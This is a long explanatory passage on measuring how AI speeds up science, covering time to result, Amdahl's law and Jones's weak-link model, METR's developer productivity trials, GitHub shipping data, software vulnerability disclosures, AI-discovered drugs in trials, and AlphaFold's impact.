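A count of validated discoveries shows how many answers a field reaches in a year, but not how long each one took. Time to result is the calendar time from posing a question to having a checked answer, so it includes the weeks when cells are growing and the months when a paper is under review.

People often quote hours of labour saved, or the speed-up on a single task, as if they were time to result. The speed-up of training code that Anthropic reports, which a later section covers, is a single-task figure. Suppose a biologist needs 16 hours to write analysis code for an experiment in which cells grow for six weeks, and an AI model writes the code in 10 minutes. The task gets almost a hundred times faster and the biologist saves two working days, but the answer arrives on the same date because she would have finished the code while the cells were growing.

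### Starting and stopping the clock

The date when a question was posed is often unclear. The unit distance conjecture took 80 years to settle, counting from when Erdős first stated it. But nobody worked on it continuously, and the time is far shorter if counted from when OpenAI's model received the problem.

When the time to result ends depends on when the result has been checked. The A-Lab took 17 days to report its new materials, but if its critics are right, it never reached a result for those materials. The time to result for OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory can't be measured until the five physicists reading it have finished.

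Unanswered questions also distort the average time to a result. Suppose half of questions take one year to answer and the other half take five. Questions posed ten years ago took three years on average. Of those posed two years ago, only the quick half have been answered, so their average is one year. A chart of completed projects by starting date would make research appear to speed up even though nothing had changed. Analysts can correct for this by counting open questions as still running, but they need a list of those questions, and few fields keep one.

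### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law describes how much a whole project speeds up when one step gets faster. It is named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the part of a program that can't run in parallel limits the gain from adding processors.

Suppose a project takes time T, and a tool makes a share p of it run s times faster. The untouched part still takes (1 − p)T, and the faster part now takes pT/s. Dividing the old total by the new one cancels T and leaves the overall speed-up:

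S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI does 40 days of work in a 100-day project ten times faster, that work takes 4 days, the project takes 64 days, and the speedup S is 1.56. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take 60 days, so S can't exceed 1.67.

After the first improvement, there is more time to be saved in the slow part. Making the 40-day part a hundred times faster instead of ten would save only another 3.6 days. Cutting the slow part by a tenth, from 60 days to 54, would save 6 days and bring S to 1.72, more than an unlimited speed-up of the 40-day part could achieve.

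p has to be a share of calendar time to predict time to result. The biologist's coding might be a large share of her working hours, but it overlaps with the cell culture, so its p is zero.

The share also has to be calculated from the time each part of the project took before the speed-up. In an analysis of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with little supervision, METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with an agent, at four times the normal speed, and four hours in meetings. The overall gain is 2.5 times, but putting p = 0.5 into Amdahl's law gives only 1.6. Without AI, that day's coding would have taken 16 hours out of a total of 20, so p is 0.8, which gives 2.5. A gain of 1.6 would be correct for someone who used to code for half the day and now does the same work in less time. The gain of 2.5 is real only if the extra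 code was worth writing.

### More projects at once

Amdahl's law describes a single project, but researchers can start more projects when a step gets faster. Suppose the 100-day project consists of 40 days of desk work followed by 60 days in an incubator. A researcher who overlaps projects can finish one every 40 days. If AI cuts the desk work to 4 days and the laboratory has unlimited incubators, the same researcher can finish one every 4 days. Results then arrive ten times as often, although each project still takes 64 days.

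Limited equipment can make the outcome much worse. If the laboratory has room for three sets of samples, it can process one set every 20 days on average, so the rate of results can at most double. If the researcher prepares a new set every 4 days, 19 sets will be waiting after 100 days. The newest will wait more than a year for a place, so the time to result will have risen several-fold even though no step has become slower.

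Researchers can also redesign the process so that the fast step reduces the amount of slow work. Suppose the 60 slow days consist of six ten-day tests in a row, because on average one candidate in six works. If researchers first screen candidates by computer and one in three then works, the project needs three tests on average. It then takes 34 days instead of 100, a speed-up of 2.9. This exceeds the earlier limit of 1.67 because Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of slow work. Agrawal and colleagues describe a case of this kind, in which an AI screen of a large set of chemical compounds found a candidate antibiotic against the bacterium *Acinetobacter baumannii*. Such a screen saves many laboratory tests, but the candidate it finds still has to go through all the later ones.

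Redesign takes money and effort. Acemoglu argues in Fortune that productivity gains from any technology require organisational change, complementary investment and training. The laboratory in the example would need more incubators or a reliable screening model before faster desk work helped much.

### Weak links in Jones's model

Economists also call the kind of bottlenecks that Jones models "weak links". Jones suggests that a field has strong bottlenecks if failure at any one critical step ruins the whole project, as it does in designing a rocket.

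Jones treats Amdahl's law as the harmonic-mean case of his model, but the two give different ceilings. If machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive, Jones's model gives the 2.25-fold gain reported earlier, whereas Amdahl's law with p = 1/3 gives 1.5. They differ because Jones lets the laboratory move its money. Removing the machine tasks as a constraint speeds progress by a factor of 1.5. The laboratory can then spend the machines' third of the budget on the remaining tasks. Their funding rises from two-thirds of the budget to all of it, which speeds progress by another factor of 1.5, for a total gain of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

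The second gain is available only where more spending speeds up the work. A larger budget can pay more technicians to process more samples, but it can't make cells divide faster or shorten a trial that follows patients for five years. Jones's figure therefore suits the rate of progress per dollar, and Amdahl's suits the time to a particular result. The last column of the table applies Jones's harmonic case, with the share measured in spending instead of time.

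| Share that AI speeds up | Amdahl, ten times faster | Amdahl, no limit | Jones, no limit and money moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.67 | 2.78 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 5 | 25 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 10 | 100 |

In both versions, speeding up a larger share of the work relaxes the limit. Jones thinks the 2.25 figure is too high for AI, because research machinery also includes microscopes, reactors and buildings. If AI performs only half of the non-labour tasks, infinite productivity at those tasks raises progress by a factor of 1.44.

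Jones also calculates that, under strong bottlenecks, a tenfold acceleration would require AI to take over at least about half of the tasks that people now do, however good it was at them. If it took over 60%, machines would need to become about a hundred times as productive, and at 80% about ten times. If machines were barely cheaper than people, handing them every remaining task would leave the rate of progress unchanged.

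These thresholds are easier to reach in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, than in drug development or particle physics. New tools can also create new work for people. Jones mentions that computing transformed some of the main tasks in particle physics, but that people still do a large share of the important tasks.

Applying the model requires knowing which tasks AI can take over. Jones suggests benchmarks such as PaperBench, which divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks that can be graded separately. The best system in his 2025 account completed 21% of them. That figure is out of date and doesn't measure how long each task takes, so it can't be used directly as p.

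### Seven hours a week

Scientists' own accounts of their work fit the model fairly well. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of more than 600 scientists with a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of over 2,600 specialised AI models. Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech carried out the study. The study's three leaders work for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell some of the tools in question.

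The scientists reported saving just under 7 hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research. If they do in 40 hours what would otherwise have taken 47, their output per hour rises by about 18%. This measures labour saved, and a scientist could save 7 hours every week without getting any particular answer sooner. Where careers depend on publishing, some of the freed time may go into more papers.

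About 44% of the same scientists said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, according to Hall (2026) in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. This is what we would expect from the incubator example, though a backlog would also grow if laboratories lost staff or funding. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports that nearly a quarter of respondents named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, and that the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

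A longer queue of ideas is useful if scientists can pick the best ones from it; otherwise, it mostly makes the wait longer. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. He hopes AI can help rank them by feasibility, novelty and expected value.

Checking AI outputs uses up part of the time saved. Hall reports that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the 7 hours don't already allow for checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it saves just over 5. In the 100-day project, spending a quarter of the 36 saved days on checks would lower the speed-up from 1.56 to 1.37. Gamble reports that health and life scientists spend the highest share of their saved time on validation, which for them can mean a laboratory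 experiment.

Robots could speed up the downstream stages, but the biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that so far they can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, likewise treats validation as the biggest new problem for science funders.

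The survey's sample is a weakness, as is its sponsorship. The team recruited American and British scientists through online panels, and Hall notes that frequent AI users may be over-represented, which would tend to inflate the average saving. The sponsorship is less of a worry for the findings about bottlenecks, because they are less convenient for a company that sells AI.

OpenAI researchers found similar optimism among ChatGPT users. In Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), *Science at the Frontier*, 98% of surveyed scientists expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field, and their most common reason was that research tasks would get done faster. The researchers note that faster tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. They also found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT.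 In most experimental fields, those tasks are unlikely to be what delays a result.

### Believing and measuring

People who report time savings have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI, and a randomised trial has shown that such guesses can be very wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which METR ran with 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

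The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The measured effect was a 19% increase. They thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast as they would have without AI, but they had worked 0.84 times as fast. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers recorded their own working time, so the trial isn't evidence that people misjudge how long a task took. Their forecasts of task length were fairly good, with a correlation of 0.64 for tasks done with AI and 0.59 for those done without it. But they misjudged how the two conditions compared, which nobody can observe for a single task. The scientists in Google's survey had to make the same kind of comparison to estimate that they saved 7 hours. Seven hours out of 47 is a 15% saving, which is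 smaller than the developers' error of 39 percentage points.

That error can't simply be subtracted from the scientists' answers, because the setting was unusually hard for AI. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers knew the code well enough to need little help. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial also tested models that are now well over a year old.

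### Trials with newer tools

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including coding agents. METR (2026) reports data on more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Original 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 of the original 16 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
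| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers seem to have moved from a slowdown to a speed-up of about 1.2 times, but both later intervals include zero. In an outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

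METR calls the data unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20. Others declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks and developers that AI would have sped up most. METR thinks the true speed-up is likely to be larger than measured, but it can't say by how much.

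Surveys avoid this problem but again rely on people's guesses. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, about their gains between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The two gains differ when AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher who uses AI to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast, but the project has gained almost nothing if the dashboard hardly matters to it.

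Even the lower numbers may be too high. Respondents put their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown, though among different people. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed gains of at least ten times on two or more questions about value. Two of them had public work it could inspect, and it concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be over-represented here as well.

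The analysis of coding agents gave the largest estimates. METR analyzed 5,305 records of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from seven of its staff in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work, and these estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times the time staff actually spent. METR regards these figures as soft upper bounds, because the model tended to overestimate human times and some of the work would not otherwise have happened. In one check, work that a staff member would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time.

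The person with the highest figure ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others ran between one and one and a half. Running agents in parallel also makes it harder to say how long a task takes. Several developers in METR's second trial worked on something unrelated while an agent was busy, and found it difficult to report their hours. If a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, waits two hours and spends 20 minutes checking the result, the task takes half an hour of labour and two and a half hours of elapsed time. The first trial, which assigned tasks one at a time, may have missed part of the gain from working this way. A study could record the start and end of each task automatically, but it would also need to count how many tasks each person finished in a week, since the elapsed time of one task doesn't show what else the developer did during the wait.

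## Downstream use of results

A correct, checked result can still make no difference to anyone. Downstream use, the last stage a result can reach, is the closest observable stand-in for its value because users have to spend money or time, or take on risk. A programmer who installs a package has to live with its faults, and a hospital that adopts a drug has to deal with the side effects. Their choices are therefore better evidence of value than a citation, which takes an author one line to write.

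In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter messenger RNA so that it wouldn't set off a harmful immune reaction. Hardly anyone outside research used the method until late 2020, when COVID-19 vaccines began to use it and reached hundreds of millions of people within about a year. A measure of use would have put the discovery near zero for 15 years. Part of the credit for the later rise belongs to other people, including the chemists who developed the fatty particles that protect the RNA. The timing also depended on a pandemic, emergency authorisations and government orders. Delay, shared credit and dependence on outside events weaken every measure of downstream use, so low use doesn't by itself mean that the results were worthless.

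### From lines of code to releases

Delay affects software least because a programmer can publish a program on the day it is finished. The most detailed evidence comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. GitHub records several stages of the work. A developer writes lines of code and saves a bundle of changes as a "commit". In a "pull request", the developer asks other people to review the changes and merge them into the project. A release is a numbered version for others to use.

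The study compared three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take a task and work on it alone. Demirer and colleagues identified adopters from Microsoft's internal usage data and traces the tools leave in public code.

They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many current non-adopters may use AI privately. They then measured how much each adopter's weekly output changed from its pre-adoption average, relative to the change for the matched developer. The table shows the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimentation had passed.

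| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Output with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228.2% | +741.3% | +658.3% | 17.3 times |
| Files | +50.8% | +187.0% | +52.4% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +35.9% | +109.1% | +33.6% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11.0% | +65.5% | +71.8% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +13.6% | +25.5% | +13.8% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10.2% | +20.3% | not measured | 1.3 times |

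The often-quoted figures of 180% more coding activity (measured in commits) and 30% more releases come from the last column. Each sums effects from separate groups of people. Autocomplete users adopted in 2022 and agent users in 2025, so nobody observed one group of developers releasing 30% more.

People tend to adopt a tool when they are about to be busy, which would inflate the measured gains from adopting it. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. Output also jumped after developers adopted these tools, but most of the jump soon faded. The long-run effect on commits was about zero for GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and 23% for Docker, which packages software and may itself raise productivity. Interactive agents raised commits by 109%, so this bias can explain only a small part of their effect.

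The estimated gain in releases is probably too low because it leaves out people who publish their first program thanks to AI. The method divides by each person's earlier average, so it has to drop anyone who released nothing in the weeks before adoption, which excludes most developers.

### Why the gain shrinks

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a version of the weak-link model, applied to successive stages of one project. Each stage combines what comes up from the stage below with human effort, such as reviewing. If the output of one stage rises by a factor G and the human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage rises by

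[0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3).

The numbers come from fitting the model to the autocomplete results. The exponent corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. For 3.28 times as many lines, the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files (1.51 observed), then 1.30 times as many commits (1.36), 1.19 times as many pull requests (1.11), 1.13 times as many projects (1.14) and 1.09 times as many releases (1.10).

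The formula also limits how much faster coding alone can increase releases. If a developer could write unlimited code instantly, G⁻³ would be zero at the first step, and releases would rise by only 9.4% after five steps. Autocomplete had already raised them by nearly that much. Interactive agents raised releases by about 20%, so if the model is right, they must also help with later stages. Demirer and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the agents' effects on files, commits and pull requests, which all exceed what the model predicts for a tool that only writes code. The researchers expect the gap between coding and shipping to narrow as agents take over more of the stages involved.

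The model is highly simplified, as they acknowledge, and it fits two free parameters to five data points. Some of the initial drop may also come from style, because agents write wordier code and 8.4 times as many lines doesn't mean 8.4 times as much work. This objection is weaker for pull requests and releases, whose number doesn't depend on how wordy the code is.

The gain is also much smaller across all programmers than among adopters. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a classifier that looked for AI-written Python functions in the work of 160,000 developers. It attributed 29% of functions in the United States to AI, but the researchers estimated that this use of AI had raised online code contributions by only 3.6%. Not every increase in releases after 2022 comes from AI. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found that new Python packages now have about 13 releases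 in their first year, up from 6 for packages created in 2014. But the rate had already reached 10 by 2019, and automated testing and publishing tools may explain the rise just as well.

### New apps and their users

Brand notes that even a release may not be the end of the process, so the effect on finished products could be smaller still. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at four places where people get software. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. Google Play had been shrinking for years, but its monthly additions recovered from 42,000 to about 60,000. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no acceleration.

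The increase in new apps did not bring more use. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings (Apple) or downloads (Google Play and Chrome) that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals were roughly stable for Apple and Google Play and fell for Chrome, where they had already been falling. Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that usage rose in none of the four marketplaces, but their usage data cover only these three.

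The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. Demirer and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the extra apps didn't help people find software that suited them better. If 21% of 50,000 new Apple apps reached ten ratings before the surge and 14% of 100,000 did afterwards, the number that found at least a small audience rose from 10,500 to 14,000. This calculation is rough because the shares and the totals don't cover exactly the same months.

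Demirer and colleagues give two possible reasons for the flat usage but can't tell them apart. The additional apps may be worse, or people may have limited time for apps and little chance of discovering new ones. In the second case, usage would stay flat even if every new app were excellent. The data also cover barely a year of software written with agents and leave out programs that companies write for themselves. A similar omission would matter in science, because a script that analyses one laboratory's data can be valuable even if nobody else downloads it.

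### More vulnerabilities found

Computer security has better records of how results are used, because specialists track both the flaws that people find and the ones that attackers exploit. When someone discloses a vulnerability (a flaw that could let an attacker misuse a program), it normally gets a number, called a CVE, in a public catalogue. METR found its clearest acceleration of discovery in this field. The table gives the counts from *How much has discovery accelerated?* for four software projects and vendors. The fourth column assumes that each project's 2026 pace continues for the whole year.

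| Software | Disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026, up to | Pace relative to 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36, 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39, 5 August | 11 times | 18, possibly 27 |
| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342, 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927, 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

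AI's share is uncertain, especially for Microsoft, where only 1.3% of the 2026 disclosures mention it. Finders may use AI without saying so, or concern about AI may have led people to search harder without it. Microsoft also dates its vulnerabilities by when it fixes and discloses them, so its series partly measures how fast it writes patches.

The additional finds are not all trivial. Across METR's sources, more severe vulnerabilities also increased, though less than minor ones. At cURL the more serious flaws grew faster, from 2 to 14, while low-severity ones rose from 7 to 22. The finds credited to AI were milder, with 12 of 15 rated low-severity, compared with 10 of the other 21.

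### Exploitation lags behind

The security company VulnCheck keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that disclosures in the first half of 2026 were 45% higher than in the previous six months, while additions to the list rose by only 10%, to 495. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts the ratio of newly exploited to newly disclosed vulnerabilities at 1.4%, down from 1.9% a year earlier.

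The extra vulnerabilities found may matter less to attackers, or attackers may not have exploited them yet. Garrity warns that exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure. The median gap for vulnerabilities added to the list in early 2026 was 80 days, so a flaw disclosed in June had little time to qualify.

One of Garrity's comparisons largely removes the delay by counting only vulnerabilities exploited within 31 days of disclosure. There were about 200 in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. Since disclosures had grown sharply, a much smaller share were exploited in their first month. This suggests that the additional vulnerabilities are less useful to attackers, at least at first. But attackers need only a few good ways in, and their own time may limit how many they exploit. If so, exploitation would stay flat even if the new flaws were as dangerous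 as the old ones.

The median gap had been 120 days in 2025, and Garrity interprets the change as faster exploitation. A simpler cause could be rapid growth in the number of new vulnerabilities, which makes recent ones a larger share of those attackers choose from. The typical exploited flaw would then be younger even if attackers behaved exactly as before.

Vulnerabilities found with AI are about as likely to be exploited as others. Garrity counted 1,061 of them, and attackers had used 14 (1.3%). He also followed a project in which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to a powerful model to find flaws in their software. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings, of which Garrity could trace 126 to published CVEs and only one to an attack. He concludes that people have overhyped AI's role in finding vulnerabilities, though many findings may stay private until developers fix them.

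Exploitation is an odd measure of a find's value, because the point of finding a flaw is usually to fix it before an attacker uses it. If defenders found every serious vulnerability first and everybody installed the patches, disclosures would rise sharply and exploitation would fall to zero. Exploitation would also be low if the finds were worthless, so we can't tell from 14 out of 1,061 whether they were useful.

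A more useful sign is the share of vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation on or before the day of disclosure. On VulnCheck's list, that share fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. The drop fits Garrity's view that AI currently gives defenders a chance to fix flaws before attackers find them, but it is weak evidence because nobody can count the flaws that attackers are using in secret.

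### AI-discovered drugs in trials

Medicine has the strictest and slowest test of whether a result is useful. A candidate molecule must go through three phases of human trials before a regulator can approve it. Phase I checks safety in a small group, phase II tests whether the drug works in patients, and phase III confirms the result on a large scale.

The usual source for success rates is a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), who examined the drug pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind the percentages. For comparison, the table uses historical rates from *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* and the data company PitchBook's industry average for phase II, as reported in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements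 Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*.

| Stage | AI-discovered candidates | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Entered trials since 2015 | 75 | |
| Succeeded in phase I | 21 of 24 (about 87%) | 40–65% |
| Succeeded in phase II | 4 of 10 (40%) | 29% or about 40%, depending on the source |
| Approved in the United States by October 2026 | 0 | |

These success rates cover trials that ended by 2023, so they are nearly three years old. Later reviews mostly repeat them, so many citations may trace back to one small dataset. For 21 successes in 24 trials, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 68% to 97%, just above the historical range. For 4 successes in 10 trials, it runs from about 12% to 74%, which is compatible with a large improvement or a large decline.

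According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, phase I mainly tests the molecule, including its safety and how the body absorbs and removes it, while phase II tests whether acting on a particular biological target helps patients. If the difference in success rates between the phases is real, it suggests that AI helps design molecules that do well in phase I but does not yet improve the choice of targets. PitchBook suggests that the high phase I rates may reflect better target selection, but better target selection should raise the phase II rate most.

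The advantage of AI-discovered molecules in phase I trials may not come from better design by AI either. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports Bender and colleagues' objection that most of these programmes work on well-understood diseases and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. A fair test would compare AI-discovered molecules with other molecules aimed at the same targets.

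Even so, a real gain in phase I alone would be useful. ProMarket puts the historical phase I success rate at about half. If success rates in phases II and III stayed the same, raising the phase I rate from 50% to 87.5% would yield 1.75 times as many approved drugs from the same number of candidates. BCG also assumes ordinary phase III success rates and, according to ProMarket, calls the net effect positive but modest.

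### Why approvals can't yet show an effect

IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) states that by October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved no drug that AI discovered or designed. It lists rentosertib, a treatment for a lung-scarring disease, as the furthest along in development. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that in rentosertib's phase IIa trial, 71 patients at 21 sites in China tolerated the drug well, and higher doses brought more improvement. IntuitionLabs lists a phase III trial as the drug's next step.

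Which AI-discovered drug comes first can depend on how AI discovery is defined. Takeda has applied for approval of zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill with phase III data from nearly 3,000 patients, and expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027. The biotechnology company Nimbus found the molecule using software from Schrödinger that combines physics simulations with machine learning. If simulation counts as AI, rentosertib is not the furthest advanced, and the first approval may be months away. IntuitionLabs evidently uses a different definition. Jayatunga and colleagues used a broad one that included older drugs AI had matched to new diseases and drugs aimed at targets AI had suggested.

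We can infer little about AI from the absence of approvals, mainly because trials take so long. The three phases take 10.8 years on average for cancer drugs, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, so a molecule that entered phase I in 2023 would typically finish around 2033. *AI in Drug Discovery* estimates that getting from a target to the first trial takes another three to six years by conventional methods. If AI halved an early stage of 4.5 years, the total would fall by 15%, from 15.3 years to about 13. Faster discovery can therefore put many more candidates into trials long before it changes the number of approved medicines.

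A few AI-discovered drugs would also be hard to detect in the total number of approvals. The FDA approves roughly 50 new drugs a year, and if approvals arrive at random, that number varies by about seven from year to year, so five extra drugs a year would take several years to detect. AI-discovered drugs might not add to the total if a company with a fixed trials budget tested them in place of other candidates.

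Decisions that have little to do with the molecule also affect the count. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes DSP-1181, which its developers dropped after phase I despite a good safety record, and lists competition and business strategy among the usual reasons for such decisions. The AI company Exscientia stopped one programme after a competitor's results suggested the approach didn't work well. Other failures had more to do with the drug itself. Recursion reported limited benefit from its drug REC-994, and IntuitionLabs reports that Schrödinger halted a candidate in 2025 after two deaths linked to the treatment.

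### AlphaFold after five years

AlphaFold 2, the version that biologists widely adopted, has been available since July 2021, so it has a longer record of use than most AI tools in science. Google DeepMind and a European bioinformatics institute published a free database that grew to more than 200 million predicted protein structures. In the preceding half century, researchers had determined fewer than 200,000 structures by experiment.

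Scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures to the public archive, and these were more likely to differ from known ones, according to an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy. This suggests that predictions have not replaced experiments. Google DeepMind cites the analysis in its own account of the system's impact. A plausible explanation is that predictions help crystallographers interpret their data. X-ray measurements of a protein crystal lack part of the information needed to reconstruct the protein's shape, and a prediction can supply a good first guess that helps to recover it.

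The experimental result suggests that the prediction step relieved a bottleneck, but the size of the effect is less certain. Laboratories that adopted AlphaFold early may already have been busier, as with the adopters of language models. The number of new structures is also an output count, taken one stage before anyone uses them for a treatment.

The same analysis found that research linked to AlphaFold 2 was about twice as likely as other structural biology to be cited in clinical articles, and more likely to be cited in patents. These citations are closer to practical use than citations from other biologists, but they show only that a doctor or an inventor found the work relevant. For example, a clinical article may mention a protein's structure in its introduction and test something else.

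Credit is hard to divide here too. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had deposited in a public archive since 1971, so its later use is partly a result of their work. Any count of new medicines that eventually follow will reflect the work of those experimenters and of the people who run and fund the trials.

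## Why output can rise while breakthroughs do not

The number of new apps on Apple's store roughly doubled while their total use stayed flat, and disclosures of software flaws have outpaced the attacks that exploit them. Many writers see the same pattern across science. A neuroscientist's essay in Persuasion, *The Real Reason Science Is Broken*, describes the effect of AI as "More papers, and faster, but fewer breakthroughs." The argument is that the extra scientific output is not progress, because breakthroughs have not risen with it.

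### Testing the argument

Monthly submissions to arXiv nearly doubled between September 2024 and September 2026, so the claim about output is secure. The claim about breakthroughs is much weaker, because the essayist infers it from studies by Hao's and Kusumegi's groups, neither of which counted breakthroughs.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on longer-run evidence, including a survey in which Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. The scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, although science had far more people and money by then. But the Nobel committees give only one prize per field each year. If the number of prize-worthy discoveries had doubled, the survey would still have included the same number of winners and missed the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Staša Milojević's count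 of unique phrases in paper titles, which grew until the early 2000s and then stagnated. Neither the survey nor the count covers the years in which scientists have had capable AI.

In parts of mathematics, evidence from 2026 contradicts the claim that output is rising without more breakthroughs. The 17 solutions to problems on Epoch AI's fixed list are real advances, though not all of them are breakthroughs. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem would be a breakthrough if it holds up.

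In computer security, discoveries have risen along with output. METR found a sharp rise in disclosed vulnerabilities, and each confirmed flaw is a new, checked piece of knowledge. But finding another flaw in a web browser would hardly count as a breakthrough.

Extra research can be useful even when breakthroughs do not increase. It can bring ordinary progress, such as a better measurement of a known quantity. Breakthroughs might also have become rarer without it. If discoveries in a field get harder every year, its researchers have to do more and more work just to keep the discovery rate steady.

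Still, output has clearly risen in most experimental sciences, and nobody has shown a matching rise in breakthroughs. There are several possible reasons, and they imply different things about what AI can change.

### Ideas that get harder to find

One explanation is that researchers make the easier discoveries first, so each new one takes more work. The best-known evidence comes from Bloom and colleagues, economists who calculated how much research effort it takes to keep up Moore's law.

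Chip density has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a steady growth rate of roughly 35% a year (ln 2 / 2). Bloom and colleagues measured research input by dividing chip companies' research spending by the pay of a skilled worker. The resulting "effective" number of researchers rose more than 18-fold. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by that number, so it fell to about an eighteenth of its early level.

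The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a news report on an early version of the study, puts the decline in research productivity at about 6.8% a year. At that rate research productivity halves every ten years, so the industry must double its research effort each decade to stay on schedule. Bloom and colleagues estimate that it halves about every 13 years in the American economy as a whole.

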